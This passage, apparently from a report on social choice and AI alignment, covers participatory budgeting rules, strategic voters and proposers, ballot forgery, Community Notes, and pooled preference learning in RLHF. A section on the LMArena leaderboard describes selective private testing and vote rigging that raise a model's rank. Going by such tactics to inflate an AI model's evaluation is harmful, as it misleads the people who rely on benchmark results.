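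A city can avoid such results by also counting the ballots with the greedy rule and using whichever outcome more voters prefer. Wieliczka's rules included a comparison step. The city could also cap the cost of each project, since the researchers saw no clear case of the problem where every project cost less than 30% of the budget. Their own solution lets supporters overspend their shares by a limited amount. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) explores another compromise, in which the city selects some projects in advance, deducts all or part of their cost from their supporters' shares, and spends the rest of the budget using a method like Equal Shares. Each of these remedies gives up some protection for minorities or excludes some popular ideas.

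In *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) used Equal Shares to recount 345 elections that had used the greedy rule. On average, the share of spending fell by 7 percentage points for public space, 6 for urban greenery and 5 for public transit. Welfare, culture and education gained. For example, the share of requested money that welfare projects received rose by 25 percentage points.

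The researchers call these changes losses and gains of "impact", but they measured project categories, not what the projects achieved. The changes may or may not be bad for a city. The greedy rule had funded more greenery than its share of the proposals. Equal Shares corrected this, but it overfunded culture and education and left transit underfunded.

The study also defines "novelty" narrowly, counting a project as novel if one rule funds it and the other doesn't. In almost every category, Equal Shares funded more projects that the greedy rule would have missed. But relatively little of the money for these projects went to infrastructure. The share for greenery was 24 percentage points lower than among projects funded only by the greedy rule, and the share for public transit was 19 points lower.

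High costs explain much of the loss in transit, but cheap projects also did worse in greenery and public space. Maharjan and colleagues suggest dividing large works into local stages, which could work for a network of bike lanes but not for a bridge. They also expect proposers to adapt, an effect that a recount of old elections can't capture. Aarau's projects took up a much smaller share of the budget than projects in earlier votes elsewhere, perhaps because the city had told residents that cheaper projects would need fewer votes.

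### When the result can't be divided

Suppose 60% of the panel in the chatbot vote want the chatbot not to give an opinion on tax policy, and 40% want it to. If they were spending a budget, a proportional rule could give the smaller group about 40% of the money. But the chatbot needs one default for this question, since it can't both give an opinion and withhold it in the same answer.

The usual definitions of proportionality offer little help when there is only one winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reviews one that entitles a united group of voters to a number of winners in proportion to its size. With a single winner, a group of 40% of the voters is entitled to 0.4 of a winner, so in practice it is guaranteed nothing.

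The Method of Equal Shares can do worse than a majority vote in such cases. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and enough money for only one of two projects. Ninety-nine voters give project A 100 points and project B 2 points, while the last voter gives A 1 point and B 2. Paying for either project takes everyone's whole share, so the price ρ depends only on the project's lowest score. B wins because its lowest score is 2 and A's is 1. If A and B were policies for a chatbot, one person's slight preference would overrule everyone else's strong preference.

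A developer could instead divide a set of rules among groups in proportion to their size. If the panel votes on 20 separate rules, a group with 40% of the members could decide about eight of them. This is the closest analogy to a budget, but rules don't have prices. Building a playground leaves a city with less money for trees, whereas adopting a rule about tax policy doesn't use up anything that a rule about medical advice needs. The developer would have to decide how much of a group's influence each rule uses up, and that decision could matter as much as the votes. Rules can also contradict each other, and the model can't follow both, however fairly the panel chose them.

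A developer could also divide the answers between groups. Because a language model's output is partly random, the developer could train the model to give an opinion in about 40% of conversations. Each group would get its share on average, but someone who asked twice might get an opinion once and a refusal the next time. That might be tolerable for matters of style, but if a rule against helping with harassment worked this way, a harasser could get help by asking repeatedly.

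Letting users choose whether their chatbot gives opinions on tax policy avoids much of the conflict over that question, and the vote then decides only the default setting. User choice doesn't work for the harassment rule, because the rule protects someone other than the user.

Training on pooled judgments doesn't avoid the choice either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cites a proof that standard preference training is equivalent to a Borda count, whose rankings can go against the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that training on a single averaged objective systematically underserved groups with minority preferences. It recommends keeping the groups' preferences separate while the reward model learns. The test used controlled data and fixed groups, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. Separate records would let a developer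 see which groups lose out under each possible default, but the developer would still have to pick a default.

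## Strategic behavior by voters, proposers and organized groups

Recounting old ballots under a new rule shows what the rule would have produced only if people who knew the rule would still have voted the same way and proposed the same projects, and they may not have. Voters can hide some of their preferences, clubs can turn out their members for a single project, and proposers can choose their projects and prices to suit the counting rule. Someone can also vote in other people's names, which is the only one of these tactics that is plainly cheating. It is also the easiest to document, because people who find a vote already cast in their name can complain.

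### Hidden preferences and organized blocs

Suppose the park money can pay for a playground or for shade trees, but not both. Of 100 residents, 60 like the playground best, and 50 of those would also be happy with the trees. The other 40 want only the trees. If everyone marks every project they like, the trees win by 90 votes to 60. If 31 of the playground's supporters leave the trees off their ballots, the playground wins by 60 to 59. Those 31 ballots look the same as the ballots of people who dislike the trees. Researchers can detect this misreporting only by finding out separately what each voter wanted, so there is very little field evidence on how common it is.

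The ballots from Wieliczka show that voting data can be ambiguous. Voters could mark as many of the 64 projects as they liked, and some marked all of them, but *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* reports that 3,328 of the 6,586 voters marked just one and another 1,456 marked two. We would expect this pattern if, say, a parents' association had told its members to vote only for the school garden, or if people had come to support the only project they had heard of. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the counting rule was new and few voters can have worked out the tactical reasons for a short ballot.

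Decidim Barcelona, the city's participation site, counts a vote only if it includes at least two projects. This may encourage people to look further down the list, but it does little against a bloc, whose members can add a project that has no chance of winning. The rule then leads them to misreport preferences they would otherwise have reported truthfully.

*Public deliberation and participation in the Madrid City Council budgets (2016-2018)* (2019) traced about half of the projects funded over three years to organized groups such as neighborhood associations, sports clubs, cycling campaigns, schools and parents' associations. Groups submitted fewer proposals than individuals but got better results, and the study found they were better at getting people to vote. Only 3.3% of eligible residents took part, so a club with a few hundred loyal members could have a lot of influence.

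None of this proves manipulation. The members of a cycling club are residents with one vote each, and persuading people to vote is normal in any election. Some of the groups' proposals also came from district forums that had already debated them, so they may simply have been better. Showing that the groups distorted the result would require knowing what the other 96.7% of residents wanted. The lack of that information also makes turnout skew hard to assess.

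Kyiv's organized groups were more worrying because their leaders already had power over the city's main budget. Transparency International Ukraine's *Kyiv's Participatory Budget Taken Over by MPs' Teams* describes how city councillors submitted projects through their teams, charities and assistants, then mobilized voters such as the parents of schoolchildren. The city disqualified several councillors' projects for serving as political advertising and banned the councillors from taking part for a year. One councillor's team got around the ban by naming other people as its leaders, including a relative and official assistants. In the next round, it had ten projects worth more than 10 million hryvnias, each with 2,000 to 5,000 votes. The city's website listed 94 projects from that team in total, while no other councillor's team had more than 11.

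The councillors' projects included playgrounds and equipment for clinics, and the residents who voted for them may well have wanted them. Their projects mostly harmed other proposers, who have no office, staff or mailing list. Councillors could also have asked for the same things through the ordinary budget, and each had a discretionary fund of 1 million hryvnias a year.

### How proposers choose prices and projects

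Proposers often have some choice over how much money to request. A cycling group could ask for enough to repaint a few lanes or enough to build a network. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) models proposers who ask for as much as they can while still winning. Each project has a minimum cost below which it can't go ahead. The paper assumes that proposers know how people will vote and that votes don't depend on the price. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no proposer can gain by changing only their own request.

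Suppose 60 residents support only the playground and 40 support only the dog run, and both projects can be built at almost any size. Under the greedy rule, the playground's proposer can ask for the whole €200,000 budget and get it, because the project with the most votes is funded first, whatever it costs. If the city instead ranks projects by votes per euro, the equilibrium prices are €120,000 for the playground and €80,000 for the dog run. At those prices, both projects have one vote for every €2,000. If the playground's proposer asks for €130,000, the dog run is funded first and too little is left for the playground. The Method of Equal Shares leads to the same prices here, because the playground's supporters control only 60% of the budget.

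The researchers tested the model on real ballots, including those from the Wesoła district of Warsaw in 2022 and from part of Amsterdam in 2019. They calculated how much each project could have cost and still won. Under the greedy rule, the most popular projects could have cost far more, while most unpopular ones would have lost at almost any price. The researchers then simulated 10,000 small price changes, in which winners raised their prices and losers cut them. Under the greedy rule, one project ended up with the entire budget. Ranking by votes per unit of cost gave each project money roughly in proportion to its support. One version of Equal Shares funded fewer and larger projects than this ranking did, which the researchers consider an advantage because dozens of tiny projects are hard for a city to manage.

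The large gap between real and possible prices suggests that proposers in these votes weren't behaving as the model predicts. They may not have known how popular their projects were, or they may have asked only for what the projects would cost. The assumption that price doesn't affect votes is also doubtful, since some Madrid projects lost support once people learned what they cost.

There are some signs of the predicted behavior, though. The researchers have seen projects with names like "improvement of infrastructure in areas X, Y, and Z", which look like several small projects bundled together to collect more votes. In Kyiv, one project asked for 20 child-shaped roadside figures at 20,000 hryvnias each, and a local activist told Transparency International Ukraine that the price was almost twice what it should be.

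Groups with several ideas can also choose which to submit. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a budget of €75,000, a parks group and a cycling group.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Park 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 |
| Park 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 |
| Bikes 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| Park 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 |
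| Bikes 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 |
| Bikes 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 |

The city uses the greedy rule and skips any project that no longer fits the budget. If both groups submit everything, Park 1 and all three bike projects win, giving the parks group €50,000 and the cyclists €24,000. But if the parks group withdraws Park 1, its most popular project, then Park 2, Bikes 1 and Park 3 win, and the group gets €60,000. The cyclists now get only €10,000, so they withdraw Bikes 1, which makes room for their two cheaper projects and raises their total to €14,000. Neither group can now increase its total. The voters have lost two of their three favorite projects, even though everyone voted honestly.

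The researchers tested how often proposers could gain by withholding projects. They took 187 real elections with at most ten projects each and divided the projects at random among imaginary proposers. With two proposers under the greedy rule, submitting everything was an equilibrium in 133 of the 187 elections, meaning that neither proposer could gain by withholding projects if the other submitted everything. With five proposers, it was an equilibrium in 130 of the 140 elections that had enough projects. Proposers could thus gain by withholding projects in only a minority of these elections, and less often when more groups competed, presumably because the money was then more likely to go to a rival.

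When withholding projects did benefit proposers, it usually hurt voters. Under the greedy rule, the number of voters with at least one winning project was on average 16 to 18% lower, by the researchers' measure, than if everyone had submitted everything. Under Equal Shares, the drop was 7 to 12%. Even when proposers saw only 1% of the ballots, using them to choose which projects to submit was almost always at least as good for them as submitting everything, so a small opinion poll might give them enough information.

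These figures measure opportunities for strategic behavior, not how often proposers act on them. Assigning projects to proposers at random also creates unlikely combinations, such as a dog run and a library from the same proposer. A real group's projects tend to appeal to the same people, which could make withholding a project more or less attractive.

### Votes in other people's names

In November 2024 the Polish city of Elbląg annulled an entire participatory budgeting vote. The mayor told a councillor that someone had filled in ballots with other people's personal data and forged the parental consent forms that minors need to vote (Urząd Miejski w Elblągu, 2024). Some residents couldn't vote because an impostor had already voted in their name. When the system closed, it had recorded votes from 11,364 people, and staff still had 1,728 paper ballots to enter. The mayor referred the case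 to prosecutors and the police and ran the vote again. Earlier votes in the city had produced only isolated cases of this kind.

The letter doesn't give the number of false ballots, perhaps because nobody knew it. Staff typed paper ballots into the same system that recorded online votes, so the city couldn't separate the two afterwards. Annulling every vote was the safe choice, but it also discarded thousands of honest ones.

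In Kielce, Poland, residents phoned the city to say they couldn't vote because someone had already voted in their name, Radio Kielce reported. More than 27,000 people had apparently voted online. The city expected to have enough money for all 86 projects, so the forgers probably gained nothing. Officials promised to text voters a verification code in future.

Kraków's 2016 budget shows how hard it can be to establish whether a vote was manipulated. The winning project would have bought three gliders and offered training and sightseeing flights. Radio Kraków's *Skrzydła nie zaspokajają zbiorowych potrzeb wspólnoty* describes an online advertisement that offered canvassers 1,000 złoty for 215 votes, about 4.65 złoty each. The local flying club denied paying for votes and said it had paid only for promotion. Two days after one man signed a list of supporters at an air show, someone opened an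 account on the voting site in a misspelled version of his name. The city said it had received no complaints that would justify overturning the result. It eventually dropped the project because auditors decided that glider flights weren't a municipal task.

Even a test that seems objective can be disputed. In 2018 the mayor of Zhytomyr, Ukraine, refused to approve a vote in which about 12,000 people had taken part. *Протокол № 22* (2018) records a meeting where the city's coordinating council for the budget discussed the refusal. An outside foundation had supplied a list of 1,068 votes from people who weren't registered in the city. People at the meeting also mentioned busing, bribery and students forced to vote, but the minutes contain no proof of any of these.

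The 1,068 votes weren't necessarily fraudulent. One member of the coordinating council was registered in another region but said he had lived in Zhytomyr for years, and the rules didn't clearly state how students could vote. A strict residency check would have excluded people like him along with any real impostors. Cities can reduce such disputes by deciding before the vote who counts as a resident and who hears complaints. Mexico City has an electoral court that hears them. In *Juicio Electoral TECDMX-JEL-293/2026*, decided in May 2026, the court upheld the votes from two polling tables in one neighborhood without putting the rest of the city's vote in doubt.

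Stricter checks can exclude residents. Many Polish cities ask voters for a national identity number, and UODO, Poland's data protection authority, points out that this shuts out people who don't have one, such as some foreign nationals. Nashville made identification voluntary in its online vote. When voting ended, the city had 13,365 online votes and, according to Nashville Scene, hadn't yet determined whether all were valid. An organizer who reports turnout before checking the votes may be counting the same person twice.

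### Why quadratic funding attracts duplicate accounts

In a normal vote, ten fake accounts add ten votes. Under quadratic funding they can do much more. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed this rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), and the Gitcoin platform has used it to fund open-source software. People donate to projects, and a sponsor tops up the donations so that a project with donations c₁, c₂, … receives

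total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The rule rewards broad support. One person who gives $100 brings in no subsidy, because (√100)² is 100. A hundred people who give $1 each bring the total to 100² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

A single donor can imitate the hundred people by opening 100 accounts. Splitting a donation of c equally among k accounts raises the project's total funding, including the subsidy, from c to k × c. Sponsors have limited money and scale the subsidies down to fit, so most of the attacker's gain comes from other projects. A hundred friends who agree to back one another's projects can do much the same without fake accounts. Gitcoin has responded by asking donors for evidence that they are distinct people and by reducing the subsidy for groups of accounts that keep donating to the same projects. The second measure also penalizes real communities with shared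 interests, because it is hard to tell them from groups that are colluding, as with the cycling club in Madrid.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses a counting rule that tries to make blocs ineffective without identifying them. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The program publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the program. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

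predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm works out from the ratings alone. iₙ measures the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. In the basic version, the program publishes a note if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

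Take two raters of average generosity, one at +0.8 on the scale and one at −0.8, with μ = 0.2.

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Rater at +0.8 | Rater at −0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to one side | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Not published |
| Appeals to both | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | Published |

If a thousand more raters from the first side praise the first note, the algorithm mostly attributes their praise to viewpoint, and iₙ hardly changes. Under a simple majority, they would have won. The method resembles the Polis score, but it places people on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups, and it fits only the existing ratings without filling in missing ones.

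The same design makes it easier to block a note than to publish one, since a note needs approval from both sides. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) tested this with simulated raters and found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% could suppress helpful notes it targeted. The simulations show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out.

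The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined about 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. Many of the rest may have been poor or unnecessary. But in *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X wasn't showing the notes on 209 of them. The center, a critic of X, chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so its sample may not be typical.

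Requiring agreement also delays publication. The institute found that the average delay had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in early 2025, although a few very late notes can raise an average a lot. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that attaching a note to a post reduced later reposts by about 46%, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most people had already seen it. A company setting a model's rules can wait for agreement much longer than a site trying to correct a rumor.

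### A leaderboard of chatbots

Public votes also rank AI models. On the site now called LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a strong incentive to raise theirs.

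In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public later placed about 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and changed its rules.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Some large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in the paper's experiments doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a similar test.

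Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose chance alone moves each measured score by about 8 points (one standard error). The highest of 27 scores will then be about 16 points too high on average. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 16-point lead wins about 52% of votes, a tiny advantage that can still separate neighboring models near the top. If the versions differ, the developer can also pick the one voters like best.

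LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its own policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to any developer. It also argued that such tests help developers find the version people prefer. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because the effect of luck on a score should fade as people vote on the released model, and a version that voters really do prefer deserves its place. But it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal access, because a small laboratory can't afford to build 27 versions. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluation services to developers. LMArena also now adjusts its main ranking for style to reduce the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers.

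Outsiders can also manipulate the vote count. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min and colleagues added false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred could raise a model's rank. Because the models' scores depend on one another, an attacker can also help a model by voting against its nearest rivals in matchups where it doesn't appear.

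### Strategic annotators

The people who compare answers for preference training can exaggerate too. Suppose five panelists rate from 0 to 10 how readily the chatbot should give its own opinion on tax policy. Their honest answers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the company uses the average, 4. If the panelist at 7 says 10 instead, the average rises to 4.6, closer to what that person wants. The panelist at 1 has the same reason to say 0. If the company uses the median, the middle answer, neither gains by exaggerating, because the median stays at 4.

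Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied the general problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. They found that existing training methods are not strategyproof, including those designed to respect several groups' preferences. They also found that a single strategic annotator can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for everyone together.

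They also proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method must in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the total benefit that the best possible model would give the annotators. For a panel of five, that is a fifth. Intuitively, serving everyone well requires knowing how much each person cares, but people will exaggerate how much they care if it gets them more influence. A method that ignores such claims is safe from exaggeration but will sometimes sacrifice one person's vital interest to several people's mild preferences.

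The worst case may be rare. One proposed method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and combines the estimates with a cautious form of the median. The method is approximately strategyproof, and the resulting model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, provided the comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer. The company must record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from each person, so the method can't be used with the many preference datasets that pool everyone's choices.

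Payments can also discourage participants from exaggerating their preferences. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun et al., 2024) adapts a classic auction rule in which participants pay for the loss that their reported preferences impose on others, so exaggerating costs them more than they gain. This could work for a few companies that share a model, but charging citizens for influence over a chatbot's political behavior would favor those with more money.

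These results concern what annotators could gain by misreporting their preferences, and they don't measure how many do. A contractor paid by the hour to compare answers has little reason to care how the model answers questions about taxes. Members of a public panel have more reason to care, particularly if they volunteered because of the issue. If the company announces its counting method in advance, it also shows them how to exploit it.

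## Learning values from people's comparisons

After a company collects its panel's comparisons, it has to turn them into an objective. It can fit a separate model to each panelist's choices and count the models' predictions as votes on each new case. Or it can pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward model, as developers normally do in preference training. Separate models show who disagrees with whom and let the organizer choose the counting rule, but they require many judgments from each person. Pooling works with a few judgments from each, but the fitting procedure then determines how the choices are counted, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

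### From self-driving cars to food donations

The first large attempt to build voting models from comparisons used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) used about 18 million comparisons to model the preferences of 1.3 million visitors and described a way for the models to vote on new dilemmas.

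The sample was huge but self-selected, and the visitors who described themselves were mostly young, male and college-educated. Even with a better sample, the main objection to basing policy on the results would have been that the law shouldn't enforce some popular preferences. Visitors tended to spare the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had rejected any choice between victims based on personal features such as age. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) also object, in *WeBuildAI*, that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are hard to translate into a working system.

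Their own project looked at how 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decides where to send donated food. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, pantries and other nonprofits. A dispatcher picks the recipient of each donation, sometimes for more than 100 donations in a day. Dispatchers often picked whoever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly could mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

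Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six people from donor organizations. All except the charity's staff joined by responding to an email. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who ate the food did not take part, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organizations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

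The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each participant compares pairs of invented recipients and chooses which should get a donation. The pairs vary in eight factors, such as travel time, the neighborhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100.
2. Software fits a model to each participant's answers. The model scores a recipient as w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + …, with a separate set of weights w for each participant.
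3. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda count combines the rankings. With m recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none.
4. The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final decision.

Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose between that rule and the fitted model without being told which was which. Ten chose the fitted model. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of a person's answers, and the handwritten rules 78%. Some of the models fit poorly, and one participant's got only 56% right, when random guessing would get about 50%.

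The form of the question also affected the values people expressed. The rule one employee wrote herself favored poor neighborhoods, but the comparisons made her think of daily operations, and the model fitted to them put more weight on travel time. She kept the fitted model because she considered it more realistic. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry kept the rule he had written, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model, because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions. An organizer who collects only comparisons therefore counts people's reactions to specific cases and leaves out the principles they would state.

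Participants wanted some people's models to count more than others. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because the study included only three employees, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each person from a recipient organization. Participants said they favored the staff because they knew the whole operation best. The process was meant to share control, but it left the organizer with almost half the votes.

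### What the voting models achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
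| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on both equity and distance, so the feared trade-off did not appear. But the replay could not test whether the chosen recipients would have accepted the food, and it applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours. The comparison also can't show that public input caused the improvement. Dispatchers were working from memory under pressure, and an algorithm designed by the staff alone, which Lee and colleagues didn't test, might have beaten them too.

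Participants' reactions are better evidence for the process itself. They generally said taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she cared about most. That disagreement was visible only because the process used separate models instead of one pooled model.

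There is no evidence that the voting algorithm ever ran in daily operation. The researchers connected it to the charity's software and let participants try it on a laptop, but they left deployment for later. Dispatchers at partner organizations still routed every donation in 2023, according to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, which describes the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, again gives results only for historical data.

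In 2024 the platform added a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of the research with Lee. It ranks recipients for the dispatcher by factors such as distance and time since the last donation. Food Rescue Hero describes a fixed ranking system without stakeholder models or a vote. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data are patchy, although the participants' models had given weight to closely related factors. It may still have made distribution fairer. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites with the fewest donations have since doubled the number they receive, though Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. The charity seems to have kept what it learned about useful factors but dropped the system for voting on them.

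This outcome fits a wider pattern. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about details instead of letting them make the main design decisions. They also point out that experts usually fix the options before people rank them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of assigning students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can even hold back social justice. In the food case, a pantry manager who thinks the charity should buy refrigerators for small pantries can't say so by choosing between two recipients.

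### How pooling hides a counting rule

Freedman and colleagues (2020) instead pooled people's answers in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and a kidney exchange finds swaps among such pairs. The researchers asked 289 online workers to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking and other health problems. They combined the answers into one score for each of eight types of patient, and used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. In simulations, this changed who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants. The researchers were demonstrating a method and did not propose the scores as policy.

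The scores came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to predict people's choices from the difference between two scores. It assumes that a single scale of scores explains everyone's choices, apart from random noise. If two groups want different things and the data don't record who belongs to which, no single scale can be right for both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative.

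The reason is fairly simple. When the fit is as good as possible, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum over B of predicted P(A beats B) = sum over B of actual P(A beats B)

The fit makes each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, though it can get individual match-ups wrong. A higher score always means more predicted wins in total, so the answer with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

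Suppose the panel in the chatbot vote compares three answers to the tax question. Sixty percent of panelists rank declining first, setting out each side's arguments second, and giving an opinion third. The other 40% rank the arguments first, an opinion second, and declining third. The company collects a very large number of comparisons, with the same number for each pair of answers.

| Answer | Against declining | Against the arguments | Against an opinion | Average |
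|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Set out the arguments | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Give an opinion | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Declining is the first choice of 60% of the panel and beats each alternative by 60 to 40. But the reward model scores the arguments highest, because they have the highest average win rate. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for the arguments, 1.24 for declining and 0 for an opinion. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer the arguments to declining, but only 40% do. More comparisons won't correct this, because the error comes from fitting one set of scores to two groups with different preferences.

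The company might welcome the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, and nobody in the example ranks the arguments last. But the arguments won only because the comparisons included the opinion, which nobody ranked first. Without it, declining would have won by 60 to 40. The staff who choose the sample answers can therefore change which of the other two wins by including or omitting the opinion, even with the same panel and honest votes. Panelists can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count.

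*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict this. If only one person judges each pair of answers, preference training respects the majority on every pair. But the majority on each pair is then just one person's judgment, so in the example the winner would depend on which panelist judged which pair.

### How far the pooled objective can fall short

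Pooling can serve people badly even when it follows the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information reduces the benefit to each of the 80% with high incomes by 1 point and increases it for each of the other 20% by 20 points. The average benefit then rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it.

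Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Pooling people's comparisons does recover this ranking if the differences between people behave like the same random noise for every answer. That is plausible for disagreements about tone, but not for a grant that matters only to some students.

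*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how large the shortfall can be. It assumes that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number s. A larger s means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2, for example, means that people could get as little as half the best achievable average benefit.

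The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is roughly s/2. A variant called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by training a model whose answers people choose at least half the time over any other model's. If people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, s is ln(99), or about 4.6, and the guaranteed distortion is about 2.34, so people would get at least 43% of the best achievable average. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly s, about twice as high. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s or have no limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

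More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because the rate of inconsistent answers shows how strong people's preferences are. People rarely answer inconsistently when they care a lot, but often do when they hardly care. If everyone always chose consistently, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close commercial chatbots come to them. Even a high average can be unfair, because it can leave one group badly served.

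A developer can find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model so that it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a public dataset in which people judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, and they trained the model without labels for which was which. Relative to the differences between answers' scores, the ranges were wider when the two halves were mixed, so they reflected the conflict between the two criteria.

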